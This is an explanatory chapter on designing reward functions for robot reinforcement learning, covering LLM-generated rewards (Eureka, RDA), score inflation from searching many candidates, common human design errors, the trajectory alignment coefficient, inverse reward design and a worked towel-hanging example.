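A designer cannot read the assumptions in a potential learned from images, because they are stored in the weights of a neural network. Most rewards used in simulation, however, are a few dozen lines of code, which language models can write. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 existing robot tasks and a new one in which a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen.

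### How the search works

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes, and writes 16 candidate rewards. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each, and the task metric scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate with figures from its training run, including the value of every reward term at regular intervals, and writes 16 revised rewards. The loop runs for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, producing up to 400 rewards for each task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

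The values of individual terms during training show where a reward fails. Ma and colleagues advised GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or discard any term that hardly changed. When they gave GPT-4 only the task metric, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single batch of 32.

Ma and colleagues needed two training stages, as well as a reward, to teach a robot hand to spin a pen. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained the same policy on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. With only one of these stages, the hand never completed a full cycle. People chose the stages and the sequence, and GPT-4 wrote the reward for reaching the next orientation.

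### The comparison with human experts

Ma and colleagues report that the generated rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because the generated rewards were at least as good on 24 tasks, which is 83% of 29.

They also report an average improvement of 52%, using this measure:

score = (generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

The score is based on the task metric that a policy reaches after training on each reward. It divides the generated reward's improvement over the sparse reward by the human reward's improvement over the sparse reward, so a score of 1 equals the human expert. If the sparse reward leads to 10% success, the human reward to 30% and the generated one to 50%, the score is 40/20 = 2. If the human reward had led to only 12%, the same generated reward would score 20. One generated reward for opening a cabinet scored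 11.98. To limit such outliers, Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3 before averaging. The 52% therefore depends on the cap and does not mean 52% more successes.

The comparison disadvantaged the generated rewards in one way, because earlier researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards. But some of those human rewards were weak. The one for pouring from a kettle led to 11% success, which GPT-4 raised to 91% in one round of revision. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

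### Feedback from watching the robot

A policy can score well on the task metric and still move oddly. Ma and colleagues asked for a humanoid that runs as fast as possible, and the first reward produced forward squat jumps. A person then typed corrections in plain English. The next reward made the humanoid walk like a duck, and the one after that made it hop on one foot. The final gait was slightly slower than that of the best policy from the automatic search, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

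Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, automated this kind of feedback with GPT-5, which can process images. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards based on them, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
3. GPT-5 examines images and reward values from three attempts by each policy. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and notes unintended behaviour.
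4. The candidate with the highest average score wins the round.
5. GPT-5 rewrites a subtask if its wording contributed to the fault, then revises the reward.

Lee and colleagues ran five rounds on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared RDA with a sparse reward for success, the dense rewards written by the benchmarks' developers, and their own version of Eureka, which also used GPT-5. They measured success, and they measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 watch videos and rate how closely the robot followed the instruction.

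| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written, dense | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | Slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

The sparse reward reached 17% success on the tabletop tasks. Only RDA solved the hardest of these, plugging in a charger. The instruction for one humanoid task was to push a package to its destination while keeping contact with it, but the robot trained with Eureka threw the package there. Lee and colleagues present better alignment, rather than higher success rates, as their main contribution.

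The alignment measure favors RDA, because one GPT model selects RDA's rewards for following the instruction and another grades the result by a similar criterion. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by using a different model for grading, but ratings from people would be a stronger test.

They also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks:

| Version | Success | Alignment |
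|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 50% | 0.31 |
| Plus starting from the last round's best policy | 55% | 0.35 |
| Plus visual analysis | 83% | 0.82 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 100% | 0.84 |

Visual analysis brought nearly all of the gain in alignment. Success also rose with the number of candidates per round, from 20% with one to 51% with two and 100% with eight. Each candidate requires a full training run, so a search took 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

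### One generated reward, term by term

Lee and colleagues show one of the first rewards GPT-5 wrote for the package task, in which the package is a cube 80 cm wide. Each term in the reward ranges from 0 to 1 before weighting.

| What earns the reward | Weight | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis about 1.65 m above the ground | 0.15 | The robot's pelvis is that high when it stands |
| Upright torso | 0.15 | Leaning into the package is bad |
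| Torso near a point 90 cm behind the package's centre | 0.15 | This is the right distance for pushing |
| Torso behind the package | 0.05 | Pushing is better than pulling |
| Hands near the middle of the rear face | 0.15 | The hands should do the pushing |
| Torso, package and destination in line | 0.05 | The direct route is clear |
| Package close to the destination | 0.15 | Straight-line distance measures progress |
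| Package moving towards the destination, at up to 0.6 m/s | 0.10 | Faster is better, up to a point |
| Package moving at about 0.4 m/s | 0.05 | This is a safe, steady pace |
| Package not rotating | 0.05 | The package never needs turning |
| Package slow near the destination | 0.05 | The robot should brake before it arrives |
| Package within 10 cm of the destination | 8 | 10 cm is close enough, whichever way the package faces |

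The two terms for the package's speed count only when the hands are in place and the robot is behind the package.

An advantage of generated code is that a person can check it and find mistakes like the one in the first term. The robot is about 1.8 m tall, so its pelvis is only about 1 m above the ground when it stands. The formula gives exp(−(0.65/0.2)²), or about 0.00003, at that height, so standing earns almost nothing from this term. GPT-5 used a constant named for the robot's standing height, which is probably the height of the head, not the pelvis.

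A less obvious fault is that the weights can reward waiting more than delivering the package. The simulator ends the episode when the package arrives, and the terms other than success are worth up to 1.1 points a step. If the robot holds the package just outside the 10 cm limit and collects 0.6 points a step, 188 steps of waiting are worth 29 points at the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used. Finishing immediately is worth 8.6, so waiting scores higher whenever at least 17 steps remain. The same bias in the optimum can make an assembly robot hold a part without inserting it.

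One early policy behaved this way. It had the package close to the destination by step 312 and kept it there until the episode ended at step 499, without succeeding. GPT-5 attributed the failure to imprecise placement, but its revision addressed a different fault, which was that the robot was pushing with its torso. The new reward multiplied the forward-motion term by the contact score of the worse-placed hand, so the robot had to use both hands. Success on this task still reached 100%, so the incentive to wait did not stop later policies from finishing.

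Eureka's search accepted a stranger term. For a hand that turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it labelled a penalty for high turning speeds:

penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) if speed is above 5, and 0 otherwise

The penalty is almost 1 point just above a speed of 5, but below 0.01 at 5.5. Spinning the object faster can therefore avoid the penalty, which is the opposite of what the label describes. The search did not detect the error because the task metric rose from 9.29 to 10.43 with the new reward.

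### Where the assumptions come from

Language models learn from existing code, so the rewards they write could easily copy familiar patterns. To test whether GPT-4 merely reproduced the human-written rewards, Ma and colleagues measured the correlation between the two during training. It was mostly weak, and lower on harder tasks. For the cabinet reward that scored 11.98, it was −0.30.

That reward still follows a familiar sequence, with one term each for moving the gripper to the drawer's handle, closing the fingers around it, and opening the drawer. Its proportions are unusual because the third term is exp(20 × opening in metres). At the 39 cm that counts as success, that term is worth about 2,400 points, while the other two are worth at most 1 each. A low correlation can therefore result from weighting familiar steps differently.

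Some assumptions come from the researchers who set up the search. RDA's prompt requires a weighted sum of terms between 0 and 1 with a large bonus for success, which helps explain the form of the package reward. The simulator code can also contain hints. Eureka removes the human-written reward from that code, but the humanoid's code still calculates a potential from the distance to a target. The robot does not observe this potential, so its main use is in a progress reward.

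The wording of the instruction also matters. HumanoidBench had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them and specified that the robot should use both hands. That requirement made pushing the package with the torso a fault, although an owner who only wants the package moved might be happy with it.

The selection metric then determines which assumptions remain in the final reward. Eureka scores the humanoid by distance covered, so a fast squat jump scores higher than a slower run. RDA averages over subtasks with equal weight. A robot that completes six of the seven package subtasks but stops 15 cm short scores 6/7 = 0.86, while one that delivers the package but fails three subtasks on posture and handling scores 4/7 = 0.57. The search would therefore keep the first robot's reward, even though that robot never completed the task.

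Someone therefore still has to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that also generates the success metric from a plain-language description, and reports better policies than Eureka's. This spares the designer some work, but the description has to include everything the designer cares about. If it doesn't mention damage to the package, the generated metric may leave that out too.

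### Why the winning score is too high

The main argument for automated search is that it can try far more designs than a person could by hand. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) gave a language model access to the full record of earlier candidate rewards, including the failures, and let it decide what to examine before writing the next batch. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, with up to 128 candidates per task, the best rewards averaged 91.8% success. Eureka reached 79.2% with the same budget and language model, and a sparse reward reached 1.4%. After 64 candidates, the new method had already passed every competitor's final result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses only text and numbers, so it can miss unnatural movement.

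Trying many reward designs also inflates the score of the best one, because scores depend partly on chance. The same reward can produce a good policy with one random seed (the number that sets the sequence of chance events in a training run) and a poor one with another.

Suppose 16 candidate rewards are equally good, each with an average success rate of 60%, and single-run results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of the 16 scores about 78% on average, and the best of 128 would score about 86%. Either winner would average 60% if the designer trained with it again.

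Real candidates differ in quality too. Suppose their true success rates also vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck then accounts for half the variance in single-run scores, and the winner's true success rate is on average half as far above 60% as its score. Averaging five runs per candidate reduces luck's share of the variance to a sixth. The table compares two ways of using 80 training runs.

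| Search | Winner's score in the search | Winner's average on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 candidates, 1 run each | 94% | 77% |
| 16 candidates, 5 runs each | 79% | 76% |

Scoring many candidates once is a reasonable way to search under these assumptions, since it finds a slightly better reward. Reporting the 94% would be a mistake, which a designer can avoid by retraining with the winning reward on several new seeds.

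Ma and colleagues scored each candidate reward on one run and the final reward on five. But their main results use the best of five searches. If they chose the best search using the same five runs, the results are still somewhat inflated. The inflation would be about 5 points if the five final rewards were equally good and luck affected the scores as much as in the example.

Li and colleagues compare the winning rewards' success rates on the single seed used in the search. They retrained these rewards on five other seeds but show those results only as learning curves. They chose every automated method's winner in the same way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 91.8% itself. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses more compute, training each of its ten initial candidates on five or ten seeds.

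Luck in training also affects whether revising a reward is worthwhile. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) separates the variation between generated rewards from the variation between training runs. Its results suggest that revision helps most when the rewards differ widely, as in simple grid worlds, and little when training luck dominates, as in its continuous-movement tests. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a more elaborate search, organising the candidates as a tree to choose better revisions, but it still needs repeated policy training to check them.

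Fresh seeds show whether a result was luck, but they don't expose a reward that exploits a feature of the simulator, because that feature is present on every seed. To find such a reward, the designer has to change the environment. The code for the package task gives the 80 cm cube a mass of only 2.6 kg, which helps explain how a robot could throw it. Testing the trained policy with a 20 kg package would show whether it can still deliver it.

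## How practitioners write rewards, and a worked design for a new task

The usual way to test a reward, whether a person or a language model wrote it, is to train a robot on it and see what happens. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how this trial-and-error process affects the rewards people write. Of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

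### Rewards that suit one learner

Their experiments used a small simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. For 200 steps, an agent moves around a grid that has food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

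A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each and changing either the discount factor γ or the learning rate. They then tested 107 rewards with four algorithms: Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). For each set-up, they ranked the rewards by the agents' performance on the task metric over all of training, and compared the rankings.

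| Set-ups compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. At 0.12, two set-ups agree on which of two rewards is better only about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. Rankings should differ somewhat between discount factors, because γ affects which behaviour is best. The learning rate doesn't affect which behaviour is best, yet changing it produced almost unrelated rankings.

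Chance probably exaggerates the disagreement, since each score averages only ten runs. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents were fed for 232,055 of a million training steps and A2C agents for 107. When Booth and colleagues ran this striking case 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap that was still large but about half its original size.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric.

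### Thirty practitioners with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

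Of the 30 final rewards, 25 had the right optimal policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants wrote a reward that could score the wrong behaviour highest.

One participant chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives the most reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty. An agent that stays at the water is usually hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.45 a step. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting and the time limit, an agent that heads for the food and turns back whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.62 a step if the food is 3 steps away. If the food is 9 steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it arrives and earns only about 0.39 a step, so the best behaviour is to stay at the water and never eat.

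Most participants (83%) had ranked the four states by how good each seemed and turned the ranking into numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

They also looked for overfitted rewards, which work well with one algorithm or group of settings but do worse than another reward with others. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. For 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the participant's final one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and chose one that scored 1,031.

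The 68% is less certain than the 53%. The margin was 20,000 steps out of a million, and for a participant who had tried four rewards, the test had nine chances to find a better one. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it does not show that the final reward was better with that algorithm and those settings.

### From a grid to a robot

Neither percentage should carry over to robotics. Robot designers have weeks instead of an hour, and many have more experience than these participants. They also face harder problems, since a walking reward can have 20 terms instead of four numbers, and no one can calculate its optimal policy exactly.

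Both kinds of mistake carry over. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues scored ranked a crash above staying parked, the same failure to add up rewards over a whole trip. In Jaeger and colleagues' driving experiments, the better of two rewards changed with the batch size. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) report in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* that a learning algorithm's settings and its reward often depend on each other, so neither can be fully tuned while the other is wrong.

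Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, one to specify the task and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then change the second version to help the robot learn, and judge the result by the first.

### Checking a reward against a human ranking

A designer can catch some of these mistakes before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, which are records of whole attempts, and a program ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The program then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

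coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In their example, a safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would rank it below. The reward's order matches most people's on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The coefficient weights all pairs equally, even though the error in this one could lead to deaths, so a designer should also check which pairs disagree.

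Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the compared trajectories start from the same situation or the same distribution of situations. A handful of trajectories may be enough to estimate the coefficient. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories agreed closely with those from 1,200, although the 12 trajectories came from agents trained on different rewards to ensure variety.

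In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% of the time with it, and 95% of the time when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so it contained no human mistakes, and the study did not count the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

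In a harder test, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the coefficient, which was based on one researcher's choice of the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Their rewards led to landings on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. Results varied widely within these small groups. The work was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

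The calculation needs no training run, so it is useful for screening rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many rewards for a racing game and trained agents only on those with the highest coefficients. A second model supplied the preferences by comparing videos of trained agents, so there were no preferences to screen with in the first round.

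### Treating a written reward as evidence

Ranking helps only with behaviour that somebody has thought to include. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer has forgotten something. Its robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account where the designer expected to use that reward.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

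P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

β represents how competent the designer is. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In their test, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, and the robot later encounters lava. The training maps contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The lava weight in the written reward is therefore no evidence of how the designer values lava.

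Suppose a robot treats reward weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava as equally likely, and a shortcut across one lava square saves 4 points' worth of steps. The shortcut gains 4 points on average but loses 6 in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case, so in this example it would go around the lava. This reliably kept the robot off the lava in their simple maps, but was less successful when the robot had to recognise the terrain using a classifier trained without any examples of lava.

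A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give the example of a giant pot of gold, suggested asking the designer follow-up questions instead. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this by choosing comparisons about features that the reward leaves open, such as a laptop near a robot that handles coffee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) learns a correction from comparisons between trajectories and adds it to the handwritten reward.

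The same reasoning can make rewards easier to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment, and a program combines the rewards, treating each as evidence. In one study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Another 30 people did a similar task on a grid.

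Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than writing one reward for all of them. Combining the separate rewards also lost 70% less of the achievable score in new environments than the single reward did. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. Participants saw the desired path and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas a real designer also has to decide what the path should be.

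Both methods must find the best behaviour for many candidate rewards. A planner can do this quickly on a grid, but a robot that learns by trial and error would need a training run for each reward. The practical lesson for such robots is to record the situations in which a reward has been tested, and not to trust it in others. In the study by Booth and colleagues, for example, 11 of the 30 rewards were right for neighbouring corners but wrong for opposite ones.

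### A constructed example: hanging a wet towel

The following example and its numbers are invented. An arm with a gripper has to hang a wet towel over a rail 90 cm above the floor. The towel starts crumpled in a tray 1 m from the rail. An attempt lasts up to 30 seconds, and the robot makes 10 decisions a second. It trains in simulation, where a program can read the position of every part of the towel.

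The first step is to define success. The towel counts as hung if the robot has let go of it, no part of it touches the floor, and it stays in place for five seconds. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2018) used a similar definition for a simulated robot that draped a cloth over a hanger. The robot earned its reward when it had released the cloth and all the corners had stayed at least 5 cm off the ground for 20 simulation steps, which excluded cloths that were sliding off.

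A towel that never leaves the tray and one draped over the robot's arm both meet the three conditions, because they are released, off the floor and stable. The test therefore also requires that the towel touch nothing except the rail.

The task metric is stricter, because the owner wants a dry towel. A person checks the towel an hour after each of 100 attempts, and the metric is the share of attempts where it is still on the rail and spread out enough to dry. This takes too long to measure during training, so training uses the five-second test instead.

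The designer could interview the owner to find other requirements, such as a limit on the arm's speed if people walk past the rail. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) automates such an interview, but it uses a language model as the stakeholder, so it may miss what a particular household cares about.

Other plausible rules describe only one way of doing the job, and the designer should keep them out of the reward:

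- **Grasp the towel by a corner.** A grip in the middle may work as well, and corners are hard to find in a crumpled towel.
- **Flatten the towel first.** It may unfold under its own weight when the robot lifts it.
- **Move slowly and never throw.** *A Data-Centric Approach For Dual-Arm Robotic Garment Flattening* (2022) describes an earlier robot that folded towels by swinging them.
- **Keep hold of the towel until it is over the rail.** The robot may do better by putting it down and gripping it again.
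- **Hang equal lengths on both sides.** A wet towel can stay up without being centred.

### Four trajectories and two rewards

Before training, the designer can write down a few trajectories and score them. The success-only reward is 1 when the towel passes the test, and the episode then ends. The distance-based reward at every step is 1 − d, or 0 if d is more than 1, where d is the distance in metres from the middle of the towel to the rail.

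In all four trajectories, the robot spends the first 5 seconds picking up the towel, which earns no points. Carrying it to the rail takes 10 seconds, or 100 steps, and earns an average of 0.5 points per step. The throw takes 1 second and leaves the towel bunched up, with its middle 10 cm from the rail. The table lists the trajectories in the order a person might rank them, and rewards are not discounted.

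| Trajectory | Success-only return | Distance-based return |
|---|---|---|
| Hung neatly, then stable for 5 s | 1 | 50 + 50 × 1 = 100 |
| Hung after a throw, then stable for 5 s | 1 | 5 + 50 × 0.9 = 50 |
| Held against the rail for the last 15 s | 0 | 50 + 150 × 1 = 200 |
| Dropped below the rail, on the floor for the last 15 s | 0 | 50 + 150 × 0.1 = 65 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The success-only reward puts four of the pairs in the person's order and ties the other two, so its coefficient is 4/√(6 × 4) = 0.82. The distance-based reward gets three pairs right and three wrong, so its coefficient is 0. It gives holding the towel the highest score, and it scores dropping the towel above hanging it with a throw.

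Discounting at γ = 0.99 changes the first result. The neat hang after 20 seconds has a return of 0.13 and the throw after 11 seconds has a return of 0.33, so the throw now ranks first and the coefficient falls to 0.55. This is harmless unless the owner minds a bunched towel. In that case, the designer could lower the reward for a bunched towel from 1 to 0.75 and raise γ to 0.999. The returns are then 0.82 for the neat hang and 0.67 for the throw.

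Adding 200 points for success to the distance-based reward changes the four returns to 300, 250, 200 and 65, which matches the person's ranking perfectly. But if the robot holds the towel at the rail for an extra 10 seconds and then hangs it neatly just before time runs out, it earns 400 points, more than any of the four. If the person ranks this slow success second, the coefficient is still 0.8, although the reward now favours wasting time. The designer should therefore include trajectories meant to exploit the reward, and check which trajectory earns the most.

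### How long the first success would take

The success-only reward passes the ranking check well enough, so the remaining question is whether the robot can learn from it. The designer can estimate this by splitting the task into stages and running an untrained policy from the start of each. Suppose it grasps the towel in 1 attempt out of 20, lifts it above the rail in 1 out of 100 of those, gets it over the rail and lets go in 1 out of 50, and the towel stays up in 1 out of 5. The chance of success is then:

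1/20 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1 in 500,000

At 30 seconds an attempt, one real robot would need about 174 days on average for its first success. Cloth is slow to simulate, but if the computer can run even 256 copies at once, the first success would take an average of about 16 hours of simulated time in each copy.

The designer measures each stage separately because whole attempts provide little information. If 10,000 random attempts all fail, the designer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The separate measurements also show where the robot needs help, in this case mainly with lifting the towel and getting it over the rail.

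### Adding help one step at a time

The designer now adds help, starting with the kind that assumes least about how the robot should do the task, and stops as soon as the robot learns reliably. To test each addition, the designer trains the robot with and without it, using the same five random seeds.

| Help | Reason to add it | Test for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier starts | Fewer than 10 successes in the first 100,000 attempts from the tray | Success from the tray rises, not just success from the easy starts |
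| Demonstrations | Learning stalls at the same stage on most seeds | Faster learning on all five seeds, with no loss of final success or speed |
| Potential | The robot still rarely completes the stage it is stuck on | Faster learning on all five seeds, with the same final success rate |
| Raw distance term | The potential does not help enough | The ranking check finds no gain from waiting, and success survives when the term is removed |

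A kind of help that has no effect would still come out ahead on all five seeds about once in 32 tries. With four kinds of help to test, the chance of at least one such false positive is about 12%, so a surprising gain is worth checking on a few more seeds.

**Easier starts.** Some episodes begin with the towel already over the rail and still in the gripper. If a random policy lets go cleanly from there in 1 in 10 attempts, 256 simulated robots will have about 25 successes in their first 30 seconds. Other episodes begin with the towel in the air or in the tray. The program can favour starts from which the robot sometimes succeeds, as Zhang and colleagues did for assembly.

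These starts should not reintroduce the corner grasp. The program can grip the towel at random points, drop it over the rail at random offsets, and discard the attempts in which it falls off. It should also vary the towel's size and weight, since a policy trained on one towel may not work on a heavier one.

**Demonstrations.** If the robot can finish from the rail but never gets the towel there, a person can steer the arm through 20 attempts. The towel-folding robot that swung its towels learned faster with imitation than with reinforcement learning alone, though its towels started flat. The demonstrations should include several grips and at least one throw. To check whether they restrict the robot, the designer can train it again with demonstrations of a different method. If the robot ends up slower or less reliable with one set of demonstrations, that set is probably limiting it.

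The simplest potential is minus the distance d, set to zero when the episode ends. Without discounting, shaping with this potential adds 1 point to the return of each of the four trajectories, so the success-only returns become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the coefficient stays at 0.82. Holding the towel against the rail no longer scores higher than hanging it.

This potential could still mislead the search, as straight-line distance did for the peg, because the robot has to lift the towel away from the near side of the rail to get it over. A potential based on how much of the towel hangs on the far side, up to half its length, would reward moving the towel over the rail. It gives no guidance before the towel reaches the rail, so the choice between the two potentials depends on where the robot is stuck.

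**A raw distance term** comes last because it can change which behaviour is best, though it sometimes works. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies for a simulated human arm in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. When the arm had to press one of four buttons, with only a distance term it learned to reach the correct button but not to press it properly. With only a bonus for success, it mostly learned to press a single button. With both, it succeeded nearly every time. When the arm had to follow a moving target, the bonus alone was enough. They did not compare these rewards with potentials or easier starts, which might have made the raw term unnecessary.

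The bonus also had to be large enough. With a distance weight of 1, a bonus of 0.25 left the arm hovering near the buttons, while 0.5 was usually enough to make it press them, possibly because each successful press gave the arm a new target, usually farther away, which increased its distance penalty.

For the towel, the designer can calculate a safe size. Suppose the distance term pays at most w points a step. As with the assembly reward, waiting one more step cannot raise the return if:

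w < 1 − γ

At γ = 0.999, the limit is 0.001 points per step. With w = 0.0005, a robot that is ready to let go of the towel expects a return of 0.98 if it lets go immediately and 0.93 if it waits 10 seconds. The designer can then reduce w to zero during training, so that the final policy learns only from success.

### What to keep out of the tuning

Whenever the designer changes the reward in response to a result, that result becomes part of the tuning. The designer therefore has to hold some tests back until the design is finished.

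The first is to retrain on new random seeds, as with the rewards written by language models.

Training with a second learning algorithm can show whether the reward works only with the first. If the designer tuned the reward with PPO, the final test could use SAC, which behaves differently because it learns from stored experience. If SAC fails, the cause may be poor SAC settings rather than the reward. The designer can check the settings by training SAC with the success-only reward from the easiest starts. If SAC learns in that setup but fails with the full design, the help that the full design adds probably suits PPO in particular.

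The last test measures the task metric on real towels that are new to the robot. If 90 of 100 towels are still hanging and drying after an hour, the true success rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If many towels pass the five-second success test and then slide off, that test is at fault, and changing the shaping will not fix it. The designer then has to rewrite the test, add a trajectory where the towel slides off to the ranked set, and set aside new seeds and new towels for the next check.
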